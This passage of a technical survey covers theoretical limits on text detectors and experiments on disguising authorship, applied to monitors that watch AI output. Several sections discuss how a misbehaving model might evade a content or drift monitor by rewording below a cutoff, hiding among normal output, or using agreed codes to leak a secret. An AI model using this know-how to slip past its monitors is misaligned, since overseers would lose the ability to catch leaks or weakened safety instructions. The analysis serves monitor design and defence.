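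No function of a text can separate two sources better than the text itself does. Any condition on a score, such as "at least 0.80", picks out the set of texts whose scores meet it. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources' scores can't exceed the TV between their texts, because the TV between texts is a maximum over all sets of texts, while the TV between scores is a maximum over only the sets that the score can pick out. Schnell (2026) writes in *Who Wrote This?* that a cruder score can lose separation but cannot create it. The same applies to an embedding or a language model's verdict.

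A better encoder can reduce the loss, but doing better than the text's own total variation distance (TV) allows requires evidence from outside the text. Schnell describes this as changing the experiment, for example by collecting a longer text, attaching a signed record of how someone produced it, or questioning the writer. A monitor's operator can similarly give the monitor the instructions the model received or ask the model follow-up questions.

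### A ceiling on every detector

The best-known limit comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They were studying human and machine text, but their theorem holds for any two sources. Suppose a detector flags every text that scores at or above some threshold. The flagged texts form one set, and the two sources' probabilities of landing in it are the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). By the definition of TV, these can't differ by more than TV:

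TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1)

AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. Under this limit, the highest possible curve starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at an FPR of 1 − TV, and then stays flat. Adding the area under the sloping part to the area under the flat part gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ [(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV)] + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

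| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A detector limited to a 1% false alarm rate misses at least 9% of bad texts when the total variation distance (TV) is 0.9, even if its AUROC is nearly perfect.

The same arithmetic applies to scores. In Frias's held-out set, the best cutoff gave a balanced accuracy of 0.550, so its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.10. No cutoff could therefore have caught more than 11% of the broken rewrites in that set while keeping the false positive rate to 1%.

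Even the best detector may fall short of the upper bound. In the valve example, where TV is 0.80, the bound is 0.98, but the best possible AUROC is 0.90. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any distribution of human text, there is a machine distribution for which the best detector reaches the bound exactly.

Whether the bound matters in practice depends on the TV between real sources, which is very hard to estimate because there are so many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as language models improve. In one test, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word piece with its group label, and compared the output of GPT-2 models with web text. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger. But the labels are a function of the text, so their TV is only a lower limit on the TV of the text itself. A drop in that limit is weak evidence that the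 text's TV also fell, and GPT-2 is now a very old model.

Critics also objected that language models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator. In principle, this makes their output so unlike human text that TV is almost 1 and the bound places almost no limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no detector could exploit this difference in a reasonable time, and they proved a version of the bound that applies to efficient detectors and adds only a negligible correction. More generally, a filter that uses less computation than the model it monitors may be unable to find differences that exist in the text.

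### Style and content set different limits

The bound applies very differently to style and content. Sadasivan and colleagues give a version for paraphrasing, which compares a model's rewrites of a passage with people's rewrites of the same passage. The rewrites have roughly the same meaning and differ mainly in style, so TV could be small. A whistleblower disguising a memo is in much the same position, and a small TV would protect the disguise from any detector.

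A match monitor has to separate texts that reveal the Leeds closure from texts that don't. If any competent reader can tell them apart from the text alone, no text belongs to both groups. The total variation distance between the groups is then 1, and the bound allows perfect detection. The Leeds rewrite passes because the score doesn't capture what the reader can see, and the theorem doesn't imply that a better monitor must miss it.

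The exception is a message that only its intended reader can recover, for instance because the writer and reader have agreed on a code. TV can then be small again, because the text alone doesn't determine the message. But if a model's message has to be clear to an ordinary reader, this bound doesn't protect the model from a monitor that reads as well as that reader.

### Many samples instead of one

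*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the pessimistic reading of the bound overlooks how much text a detector may have. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can collect many posts. The paper proves that a detector with enough samples can tell apart any two sources that are not identical.

The theorem assumes n independent samples, all from the same source, and a TV of δ > 0 between the two sources for a single sample. Some set of texts is then more probable under one source than the other by δ. The proof counts how many of the n samples fall in that set and compares their share with the midpoint between the two probabilities. Each kind of error has a probability of at most e^(−nδ²/2), so the TV between whole batches satisfies

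TVₙ ≥ 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

This approaches 1 as n grows, however small δ is. According to the theorem, reaching an AUROC of ε takes a number of samples on the order of (1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)). The proof gives an explicit count:

n ≥ (1/δ²) ln(2/(1 − ε))

For δ = 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.99, this comes to about 530 samples. That number is too low to be a guarantee, because the proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, and the valve example shows that it may not. The best detector is certain to reach only (1 + TV)/2. Using that value instead gives

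n ≥ (2/δ²) ln(1/(1 − ε))

or about 920 samples. The conclusion survives the correction: two sources that no detector could separate with an AUROC above 0.595 from one text become almost perfectly separable with several hundred more.

The number of samples needed grows with the square of 1/δ, so halving the distance δ quadruples it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes this growth as exponential, which overstates the difficulty.

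Some pairs of sources can be told apart with far fewer samples. Suppose a misbehaving model writes exactly like an honest one except that, one time in ten, it produces a sentence the honest model never would. The TV is again 0.1, but 38 samples are enough for an AUROC of 0.99, because a single such sentence identifies the misbehaving model. A model is harder to catch when the same TV comes from small differences across all its output.

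### How the assumptions fit a monitor

Real samples are rarely independent. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document depend on each other, and that a teacher can't ask a student for hundreds of essays. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for groups of dependent sentences. Under this theorem, the number of samples needed for detection rises as the groups get larger and the dependence gets stronger. In their experiments, detectors also improved with longer or pooled texts.

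The operator of a widely used model has plenty of output to examine, but a fixed-threshold monitor scores each text separately and never combines the evidence. Pooling evidence across texts could reveal that a model tends to soften safety instructions, though it would come too late to prevent a single leak of a secret.

The theorem also assumes that every sample in the batch comes from the same source, but a misbehaving model might behave normally most of the time. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which a share α of a machine-written text is human-like. This in effect reduces the distance from δ to (1 − α)δ and multiplies the required number of samples by 1/(1 − α)². If nine-tenths of the output is indistinguishable from normal output, the number of samples required rises from 920 to about 92,000.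 *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) extends the analysis to dependent sentences and finds that human-like passages make detection harder there too.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the impossibility result and the reply to it also assume just two sources of text, with known distributions. But acceptable text comes from many sources, because users ask for different things in different styles. A monitor has to keep false alarms low for all of them, so detection depends on the distance between bad text and the acceptable text most like it. More samples won't help if some legitimate use produces the same distribution of scores as misuse.

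Rewriting can also shrink this distance. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rewriting can bring a model's distribution of texts arbitrarily close to a person's, given enough samples of that person's writing. One version of the proof assumes that a single number describes how the person chooses among the allowed phrasings on every topic. Another drops that assumption but may need far more samples. Both versions require that the rewriting can move freely among all the allowed phrasings of a text, and stricter limits on acceptable rewrites can slow the process. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how quickly this would happen with real text.

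This is consistent with the sample theorem. Schnell points out that one line of work is about what happens when a writer makes two distributions more similar, while the other is about how much an operator can learn from the remaining difference by collecting evidence. If the model adapts, the number of samples the operator needs can keep rising.

### Searching a record of past output

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the developer stores everything the model writes, and the detector searches that store for a close match to the text in question. This defence doesn't depend on machine text differing from human text.

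To see why the TV bound on text doesn't limit this method, suppose a person and a model each pick one of a million possible texts at random. Their distributions are identical, so TV is 0 and no detector can identify the source better than chance from the text alone. But if the developer has stored 1,000 of the model's outputs, a detector that flags exact matches catches any of them that turn up later, and it flags the person's text at most 0.1% of the time. The bound still holds for the text and the stored record together, but the relevant TV is then about 0.999.

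The example relies on exact copies, but a rewritten output has to be matched to its stored original by similarity. Detection then depends again on the opening question of whether a text can keep the original's meaning and still score below the cutoff when compared with it. Because of the stored record, detection doesn't require human and machine writing to differ, but the record can't make up for a poor similarity score.

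### The watermark theorem

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a model's output so that a detector with a secret key can recognize it later. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, studied "strong" watermarks, which nobody with limited computing power could remove without noticeably damaging the output. They proved that such watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

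- The attacker can judge how good a response is, at least up to the level of the model's own output.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, repeated often enough, lead throughout the space of good responses.

Under these assumptions, an efficient attacker can turn a watermarked response into one that is at least as good and very probably carries no watermark. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as strong as the one that wrote the response.

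The assumptions are plausible for essays and other open-ended tasks. They fail when a prompt has only one good answer, but then there is no room for a watermark either. The theorem doesn't cover weaker watermarks that only need to survive limited changes.

The result doesn't apply directly to similarity monitors, because the proof depends on the randomness of the key. A useful watermark must have a low false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues define to mean that any given text not written by the watermarked model has only a small chance, over the choice of key, of triggering the detector. This guarantees that good responses without the watermark exist. A match monitor has no random key, and its false positive rate counts only acceptable texts. It could in principle flag every text that reveals the Leeds closure and still raise few false alarms. We therefore can't determine from the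 theorem whether any text in C falls on the permitted side of the cutoff.

The attacker in the theorem also has an easier task than a model that needs to convey a specific message. Zhang and colleagues state that their attack preserves quality but not meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker can replace the watermarked essay with a different one that would earn the same grade. A model trying to leak a particular fact fails if the rewrite loses that fact, even if the text is well written.

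### The cost in meaning

None of these theorems gives a value for R(t). The paraphrasing version of the TV bound starts from texts "with similar meanings" but doesn't measure how similar they are. Ponde and colleagues come closest to including meaning by requiring every allowed rewrite to reach a minimum on a scale of preserved meaning. But they assume that such a scale exists and that enough texts reach the minimum, and they leave open how to compute the scale. Only experiments with real rewrites can show how much meaning a message loses when it is changed enough to score below a cutoff.

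## Experiments with people and software disguising an author's style

The oldest experiments on rewriting text to lower a score come from stylometry. Volunteers, and later programs, tried to hide who had written a text, and researchers counted how often attribution software still identified the author. Fewer researchers checked whether the text kept its meaning. The programs date from about 2012 to 2022 and were clumsier than current ones, but the tests still show how much a result depends on the detector and on how researchers measure meaning.

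### Forty-five untrained writers

In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked people unfamiliar with stylometry to disguise their writing. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each writer supplied about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays and work reports. The writers then described their neighbourhood in 500 new words while trying to hide their style, without guidance on how to do so. Finally, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in his style. The whole job took about an hour.

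Brennan and colleagues ran the passages through three attribution methods:

- A neural network used a handful of simple measurements, including average sentence length and a readability index.
- A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, used 557 features, 403 of which were frequencies of function words.
- A synonym method gave weight to words for which the writer had many alternatives.

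The synonym method is the closest of these to a match monitor, because it adds up the words that two texts share. Its score for an unknown text u and a known text k is

score(u, k) = Σ s(w) × n(w)

The sum runs over the shared words, where s(w) is the number of synonyms that a dictionary lists for the word w, and n(w) is how often the two texts share it. For example, a word with six synonyms that the texts share twice adds 12 points. A word with no synonyms adds nothing, because the writer had no alternative to it. The software names the author whose known writing gets the highest score.

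On the writers' ordinary work, the best accuracy was over 95%. The neural network did much worse, falling from 63% to 25% as the number of candidate authors rose from 5 to 40. On the disguised passages, accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing, which is 20% for five candidates and 2.5% for 40. In Brennan and colleagues' detailed results, the support vector machine stayed above chance, so their conclusion that no method beat chance is slightly too strong. When they added the novelist McCarthy to the candidates, the software attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The support vector machine made this mistake about half as often as the other two methods.

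Amateurs achieved this much evasion with only an hour's work. But they wrote new passages instead of rewriting old ones, so they had no original message to preserve, and the experiment doesn't measure how much meaning survives disguise. A writer who found a sentence hard to disguise could write about something else.

This freedom may explain an apparent disagreement. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, a survey of deceptive writing and its detection, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) consider disguise by hand difficult, slow and unsuitable for most people. The results from Brennan's volunteers seem to contradict this, but the volunteers only had to describe some neighbourhood, while a whistleblower rewriting a memo has to keep its facts.

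Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the change of topic. The software learned each person's style from essays and reports, then had to recognize it in a description of a neighbourhood. Brennan and colleagues did not collect a second description in each writer's normal style, so their data don't show how much of the drop came from the disguise and how much from the new topic. In the imitation task, as they note, the story they assigned resembled the events in the extract, and this shared subject matter may have made the imitations look more like McCarthy's writing.

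In both tasks, the writers used shorter sentences and simpler words than usual. Many said afterwards that they had tried to "dumb down" their writing and use less descriptive language. Disguising an existing memo this way would probably remove some of its detail, though the study didn't test this.

Some earlier evidence suggested that a disguise might need very few changes. Brennan and colleagues recount a 2006 study of the *Federalist Papers*, 18th-century essays whose authorship historians long disputed. In it, Kacmarcik and Gamon calculated that changing 14 words per 1,000 would shift the attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. However, they changed only the numbers given to the classifier and never produced the altered essays, so it is unclear whether a readable essay could have those numbers.

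### Translating a text and back

Brennan and colleagues ran only one true rewriting test, which used machine translation. They translated unmodified passages by a smaller group of 12 authors into German, Japanese, or German and then Japanese, translated them back into English, and ran the attribution software again.

Translation lowered accuracy far less than the volunteers had. The synonym method correctly attributed 84.5% of the original passages, 80.5% after translation into German and back, and 84.8% after translation into Japanese and back. Two classifiers that used only the simple measurements started at about 65% and fell to between 44% and 59%. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. One translation service lowered the simple classifiers' accuracy much further when the text passed through both languages, but the synonym method remained accurate.

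The translations also damaged the meaning. One test sentence, from *The Road*, included the words "the things you put into your head are there forever". After translation through German and Japanese, it began "You are dead, that there always is set". A simpler sentence about people who "passed through the city at noon of the day following" came back as "They crossed the city at noon the next day", which kept the meaning but hardly disguised the style. Brennan and colleagues found some translations that changed the wording and kept the meaning, but far more that were garbled, wrong or barely altered.

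The translation software of that time worked from statistics about short phrases, and neural systems have since replaced it, so the result is little evidence of what translation can do now. Within the same study, though, results differed greatly depending on whether the message had to be kept. People who could choose their content reduced attribution almost to guessing, while the software, which had to work with fixed content, usually either failed to disguise the author or lost the meaning.

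### The PAN competitions

PAN, a series of evaluation campaigns on plagiarism and authorship, explicitly required obfuscators to preserve the text's message. In *Author Obfuscation*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2016) tested three obfuscation programs against 44 authorship verification programs that teams had submitted to earlier PAN contests. The campaign graded each obfuscator on whether it was safe (nobody can attribute its output to the original author), sound (the output paraphrases the original), and sensible (the output is well-formed and inconspicuous). Software measured safety, and a person judged the other two criteria.

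Under the soundness criterion on PAN's 2018 task page, rewritten texts must be "textually entailed with" the originals. If this means only that the rewrite must follow from the original, a program could delete half of the facts and still meet the criterion, since what remains would still be true. A paraphrase has to keep all of the facts, and the deleted ones could include the whole of a leaked secret or a safety instruction.

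In *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018) tested all seven obfuscators that teams had submitted by then against the same 44 verifiers, and changed how they measured safety. The old measure was the share of a verifier's correct "same author" decisions that the obfuscator reversed, averaged over all the verifiers. An obfuscator that reversed one of a poor verifier's two correct decisions would score 0.5 against it, the same as for reversing 40 of a good verifier's 80, although fooling the good verifier is a much greater achievement.

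The new measure awards points for each correct decision that an obfuscator reverses:

points = effectiveness × coverage × unambiguity

Effectiveness is 2 × accuracy − 1, with a minimum of 0. A verifier with 95% accuracy has a weight of 0.9, and one with 55% accuracy has a weight of 0.1. Coverage reduces the weight of verifiers that make nearly the same errors, so several copies of one method count as one. Unambiguity is the weighted share of verifiers that got the pair right before rewriting. An obfuscator loses points in the same way if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

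The weights were needed because some verifiers gave the same answer to every pair in the 2015 test set and had accuracies between 50% and 55%. The new measure ranked the seven obfuscators in the same order as the old one, so these weak verifiers hadn't distorted the ranking. They could easily do so in another contest, though, and an average that counts all verifiers equally is a poor guide to how well a disguise would work against a good one.

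The safest program earned about 43% of the points a perfect obfuscator would have earned. None of the 44 verifiers took steps to counter disguise, so the program would probably score lower against verifiers that did.

One assessor judged three rewritten texts from each program, with spot checks on others. Four of the seven programs, including the safest, got the lowest grade for keeping the meaning. Only a 2016 program that changed little got consistently good grades. A 2018 entry by Kocher and Savoy used 20 rules, such as replacing "'ll" with "will", and its output was the most readable of all, but it was less safe than that year's other entry, by Rahgouy and colleagues. The Rahgouy program produced some passages that read very well and others that meant nearly the opposite of the original. Potthast and colleagues warn that it removed large parts of the text, which makes its safety score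 hard to interpret.

The researchers concluded that existing programs either disguised the author somewhat but spoiled the text, or preserved the text but gave little protection. The individual grades are unreliable because they come from one assessor and three texts, but the overall pattern was strong. A better writer might still have disguised the author while preserving the text.

Gröndahl and Asokan similarly concluded from the wider literature that no automatic method could reliably disguise an author while staying faithful to the original, and they urged researchers to rule out drastic changes of meaning. Their next attempt was ParChoice (2020), which combined several paraphrasing methods to change a text's style.

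### A stronger test of four rewriting methods

Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, suspected that earlier studies had overstated evasion by using weak opponents. In one case, researchers had tested an obfuscator against the very classifier and features that it had used to choose its changes. Altakrori and colleagues re-examined that program and three other methods:

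- Mutant-X, the program in question, searches for word replacements with similar embeddings and uses an attribution classifier's probabilities to decide when the disguise has worked.
- A*, a search method, changes a text at the lowest possible cost until its three-character sequences resemble those of a target author.
- Lexical substitution hides random words and has the language model BERT fill the gaps.
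- Back-translation sends the text through other languages, this time with a neural translation model.

Only Mutant-X and A* were specialized tools for disguising an author's style. The other two were baselines, simple methods that a specialized tool should beat.

The main test used an identifier that ignores most of a text's subject matter. It replaces every word outside a list of common English words with asterisks, then looks for patterns in what remains. The researchers chose it because it had done best when authors wrote about different topics, as they often would in a real investigation. One set of texts came from the essays and reports that Brennan's volunteers had supplied, and the other consisted of Reuters news stories.

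When choosing among five authors from the volunteers' corpus, the identifier was right for 96.4% of the original texts. Back-translation lowered this to 84.0%, Mutant-X to 86.4%, lexical substitution to 91.5% and A* to 93.5%. With ten authors, back-translation lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 64.2%, again the largest drop. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time with five authors and 10% with ten, so the identifier was still right most of the time, and far more often than chance, even after back-translation. The test set had only about seven documents per author, so a few documents more or less would change these percentages noticeably.

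The methods lowered accuracy even less on the news stories. With ten authors, accuracy on the originals was 67.3%, and no method lowered it by more than 3.3 points, a difference of 5 of the 150 test stories. Lexical substitution didn't lower it at all.

Altakrori and colleagues then repeated the tests with other identifiers. These are the accuracies for the five authors from the volunteers' corpus, in percent:

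| What the identifier uses | Original | A* | Back-translation | Lexical substitution | Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built style features | 81.2 | 51.3 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 81.2 |
| Sequences of parts of speech | 90.0 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| Sequences of characters | 91.5 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Sequences of words | 96.4 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Characters, with less common words masked | 88.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
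| Words, with less common words masked | 96.4 | 93.5 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 86.4 |

A* cut attribution accuracy by 30 points when the detector used hand-built style features, but by less than two points when the detector used word sequences on the same rewritten texts. Because the result depends on both the disguise and the detector, a claim that some method "defeats attribution" means very little unless it names the attribution method.

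An operator also can't tell from an identifier's accuracy on ordinary text how well it will resist disguise. Two of the identifiers in the table were right 96.4% of the time on the original texts, but back-translation lowered one's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points and didn't change the other's.

The most likely explanation is subject matter. The identifier that lost no accuracy had access to every word, and the examples that Altakrori and colleagues print from this corpus cover subjects such as Angola's history and internet privacy. A translation that changes "Over half of Cuba's doctors" to "More than half of the Cuban doctors" alters the style but still mentions Cuba and doctors. In both corpora, and with either number of authors, no rewriting method lowered the word-sequence identifier's accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

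This supports the worry that results on disguising authors overstate how easily a model could evade a monitor that matches content. But a detector that uses the subject of a text may confuse two authors who write about the same thing, an error the experiment doesn't measure.

### Opposite verdicts on meaning

Altakrori and colleagues also measured how much content survived, using a sample of 212 sentences, or about 42 for each version of the text. Their measures included BLEU, BERTScore (which compares embeddings of the words in the two texts) and QuestEval (which generates questions from the original and checks whether the rewrite gives the same answers).

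| Version | BLEU | BERTScore | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Mutant-X | 0.746 | 0.976 | 0.555 |
| A* | 0.766 | 0.966 | 0.582 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.593 | 0.965 | 0.599 |
| Back-translation | 0.312 | 0.958 | 0.620 |

Measured by BERTScore, Mutant-X kept the most meaning of the four methods and back-translation the least. Question answering gave exactly the opposite order. This is an example of the circularity problem, because BERTScore is higher when the wording stays close to the original, and a rewrite is supposed to change the wording.

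Unaltered text scored only 0.678 on question answering when compared with itself, so the practical maximum is well below 1. Back-translation scored 0.058 below that maximum and Mutant-X 0.123 below it. Each method was tested on so few sentences that the two middle-ranked methods could easily swap places. Altakrori and colleagues acknowledge their lack of human ratings as a limitation. They trust question answering more because it had agreed better with human judgments in research on summaries, and because the back-translated sentences they read mostly expressed the same content in new words.

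Their printed examples, which they selected to show typical problems, help explain the low scores for word replacement. Mutant-X turned a "woman" who had broken her arm into a "schoolgirl". Lexical substitution changed "They are generally expensive" to "They are not expensive", the kind of one-word reversal that similarity scores handle badly. A* misspelled words and moved an event from the seventeenth century to the "seventeenth week". Back-translation also made mistakes, such as turning a "modest stipend" into a "modest stock exchange".

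In the same table, even back-translation, which changed the wording most, kept an average BERTScore of 0.958. A match monitor that held the original sentences and used BERTScore with a cutoff of 0.95 would have flagged the average rewrite from every method. One that used BLEU with a cutoff of 0.5 would have passed the average back-translated sentence and flagged the average from the other three methods. The programs weren't designed to lower either score, so this is a weak test of evasion, but it shows that a disguise can work against one kind of comparison and fail against another.

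### Wrong answers and uncertain ones

An attribution program always picks someone from its list, so a successful disguise may put the blame on an innocent person. Altakrori and colleagues measured this risk by looking at how sure the program was. If it gives each of n candidates a probability p, its normalized entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

The value is 0 when the program gives one candidate all the probability and 1 when it gives every candidate the same probability. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.73, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.99. The program picks the same candidate in both cases, but in the second its choice is close to a guess.

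For the five authors from the volunteers' corpus, normalized entropy averaged 0.739 on the original texts. Back-translation raised it to 0.823, the largest increase of the four methods. Mutant-X lowered it slightly to 0.726, even though it also caused the identifier to make more errors. This is probably because Mutant-X stops as soon as its own classifier attributes the text to another author, whereas back-translation pushes everyone's writing towards a general style.

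If a disguise mostly makes the detector unsure, the monitor's operator can send uncertain cases to a person or a slower check, but nothing singles out the texts that the detector gets wrong with confidence. The operator can't tell uncertain results from confident ones if the monitor reports only whether a score crossed a fixed threshold.

### Recognizing and undoing a disguise

Someone investigating an anonymous text can also look for signs that it was disguised. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, call an obfuscator stealthy if its use is hard to detect. They found that the leading obfuscators were not stealthy, because their changes made the text less smooth in ways a language model could measure. PAN's assessor had noticed this by eye when grading texts full of odd punctuation and misplaced words.

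Gröndahl and Asokan are cautious about the prospects for detecting disguised text. The few earlier studies that tried to recognize an obfuscator's output succeeded, but each covered only a few methods. Different methods leave different traces, so a general detector would be hard to build. It would also depend on the rewriting being clumsy, and current language models rewrite less clumsily. AI assistants also paraphrase as part of their normal work, so signs of rewriting would not by themselves be grounds for suspicion.

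Their survey also looked for signs of deception in general, such as emotional language, vagueness or a lack of first-person narration. The findings contradicted each other. For example, some studies associated lying with more first-person pronouns and others with fewer. Gröndahl and Asokan found no evidence of a style that marks deceptive text across subjects, and they recommend comparing the content of texts. This is a fair argument for a content monitor, provided that its score responds to content, but the similarity scores that Frias audited often did not.

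Investigators can also train attribution software on disguised text. In experiments published in 2022, an attributor built specifically for disguised documents came within 5% of its accuracy on undisguised text. A more general version, trained adversarially on disguised examples, came within 10%. Much of the evidence of authorship that the original attributors missed was therefore still in the text, and they failed because they had not been trained on writing of that kind.

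The training worked less well when the attributor was wrong about whether someone had disguised the text or which obfuscator they had used. Accuracy could then fall by up to 20%, compared with up to 32% for an attributor without the training. A monitor's operator would face the same difficulty if a model found a new way to reword its output, because the operator would have no examples of it to train the monitor on.

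## Studies of language models hiding or imitating an author

Older programs for disguising an author's style failed largely because they wrote badly. Language models write fluently, and in tests they hide authors fairly well but usually fail to imitate a particular person convincingly.

### Why imitation is harder

Many authorship verifiers use embeddings trained to respond to style. They compare two texts by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a small distance means a similar style. Let d be the distance and τ the cutoff. A new text x hides its author from a verifier that holds the author's earlier text A if

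d(x, A) ≥ τ

and passes as the work of someone else, who wrote text B, if

d(x, B) < τ

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, give realistic values for these distances. They tested LUAR, a widely used style embedding, on Amazon product reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The best cutoff was about 0.26, and the AUROC was 0.96.

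A reviewer who wants to hide has to increase the distance from their own writing from about 0.20 to more than 0.26, and any change of style that does this will work. An impersonator has to reduce the distance from one particular person's writing from about 0.37 to within 0.26, and most changes of style won't bring the text closer to that person's. Rewriting everything as bland office prose would therefore hide almost anyone, but it would almost never work as impersonation.

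The gap between hiding an author and imitating one can be fairly small when the attacker puts in some effort. Gupta and Ishihara cite *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), in which Alperin and colleagues used open-source language models to attack authorship verifiers. The attacks' best success rates were 92% for hiding and 78% for impersonation.

Imitating an author is only loosely similar to evading a drift monitor, so poor results at impersonation are weak evidence that drift monitors are safe. An impersonator has to express new content in someone else's style, whereas a model facing a drift monitor often has the reference text and can copy nearly all of it, changing only a word, such as "closed" to "open".

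### Hiding one text at a time

Three systems from 2024 are the usual starting point for work on hiding an author. Fisher and colleagues built two of them. JAMDEC uses small language models to generate many rewrites and filters out the poor ones, while StyleRemix adjusts individual elements of style. Bao and Carpuat's Keep It Private trains a model to balance privacy against meaning and fluency.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, used a small language model to describe an author's writing habits and then rewrite the author's texts to suppress those habits. They tested this on 15,070 blog posts by ten authors and 3,959 Google reviews by nine, with classifiers trained on the original texts as the detectors. They report F1, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names an author with what share of that author's texts it finds. A perfect classifier scores 100.

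They also tried a plain paraphrase, a second model, and a version told to write neutrally but given no description of the author. They measured retained meaning as the average cosine similarity from three general-purpose embedding models.

| Version | Blogs: cosine | Blogs: F1 | Reviews: cosine | Reviews: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.000 | 66.5 | 1.000 | 76.8 |
| Style-aware, MiniCPM3-4B | 0.820 | 49.5 | 0.890 | 47.9 |
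| Plain paraphrase, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.752 | 36.6 | 0.791 | 29.4 |
| Neutral style, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 24.1 | 0.746 | 22.6 |
| Style-aware, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.702 | 26.0 | 0.709 | 20.8 |

Within each set of texts, the rewrites with higher cosines were always easier to identify. Because of the circularity problem, the table can't show how much meaning the rewrites lost, so it can't confirm the apparent direct trade of meaning for anonymity.

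A baseline that adds random noise averaged a cosine similarity of 0.812 on the blogs, compared with 0.702 for the style-aware rewrite. Yet in the example that Khan and colleagues print, the noisy method cut a post on several subjects down to one sentence about blog designs. The style-aware rewrite kept more of the post, although an article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns".

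Khan and colleagues also measured the loss of rare, informative words. The plain paraphrase kept more content than the style-aware rewrite on both this measure and cosine similarity. They still call the paraphrase the least useful version, which only their fluency results support.

The disguise still worked moderately well after the researchers retrained the review classifier on rewritten texts. Retraining raised the classifier's F1 to 35, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost.

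### Hiding many texts at once

A detector can sometimes identify an author from 16 posts even when the traces in each post are too faint to identify them on their own. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) presents a system that chooses rewrites for all of an account's posts together, so that the account as a whole is hard to recognize.

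They tested the system on Reddit posts about financial hardship and on blog posts, with 250 users in each set. The main detector used LUAR to rank the candidate accounts and succeeded if the right one was in the top eight. Random guessing among the 250 would succeed 3.2% of the time. A natural language inference model scored whether each rewrite preserved the original's meaning, with a maximum score of 100. The table shows the results for one version of this system beside the main results from Khan and colleagues.

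| Study and texts | Detector's measure | Original | Rewritten | Retained meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, blogs | F1, ten authors | 66.5 | 26.0 | cosine 0.70 |
| Khan and colleagues, reviews | F1, nine authors | 76.8 | 20.8 | cosine 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues, 1 Reddit post | right account in top eight | 45.6% | 3.6% | inference score 55.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, 16 Reddit posts | right account in top eight | 100% | 60.7% | inference score 72.9 |
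| Ma and colleagues, 1 blog post | right account in top eight | 52.4% | 2.0% | inference score 55.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, 16 blog posts | right account in top eight | 99.2% | 61.4% | inference score 75.7 |

The detector did little better than guessing when given one Reddit post, but succeeded more often than not when given 16. Detection theory would predict this improvement, which occurred even though the system had chosen its rewrites to prevent it.

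The older systems gave less protection. On 16 Reddit posts, the detector's success rate was 97.8% against Keep It Private and 74.8% against JAMDEC. Their inference scores were 72.8 and 45.8, so JAMDEC gave modestly better protection but lost a lot of meaning.

The system used LUAR to select its rewrites, which could have made LUAR unusually easy to evade. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second detector, based on sequences of characters and words, that was not used in the selection. Its success rate on 16 Reddit posts fell from 79.2% to 22.4%, so the protection wasn't limited to LUAR.

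Inference scores for different numbers of posts are not comparable, because the score probably depends partly on how much text the model compares. JAMDEC's score on Reddit rose from 20.2 for one post to 45.8 for 16, although it rewrites each text separately, so pooling posts can't improve its writing. A good score is also weak evidence that no important detail has changed, because an inference model did little better than chance on the held-out half of Frias's audit.

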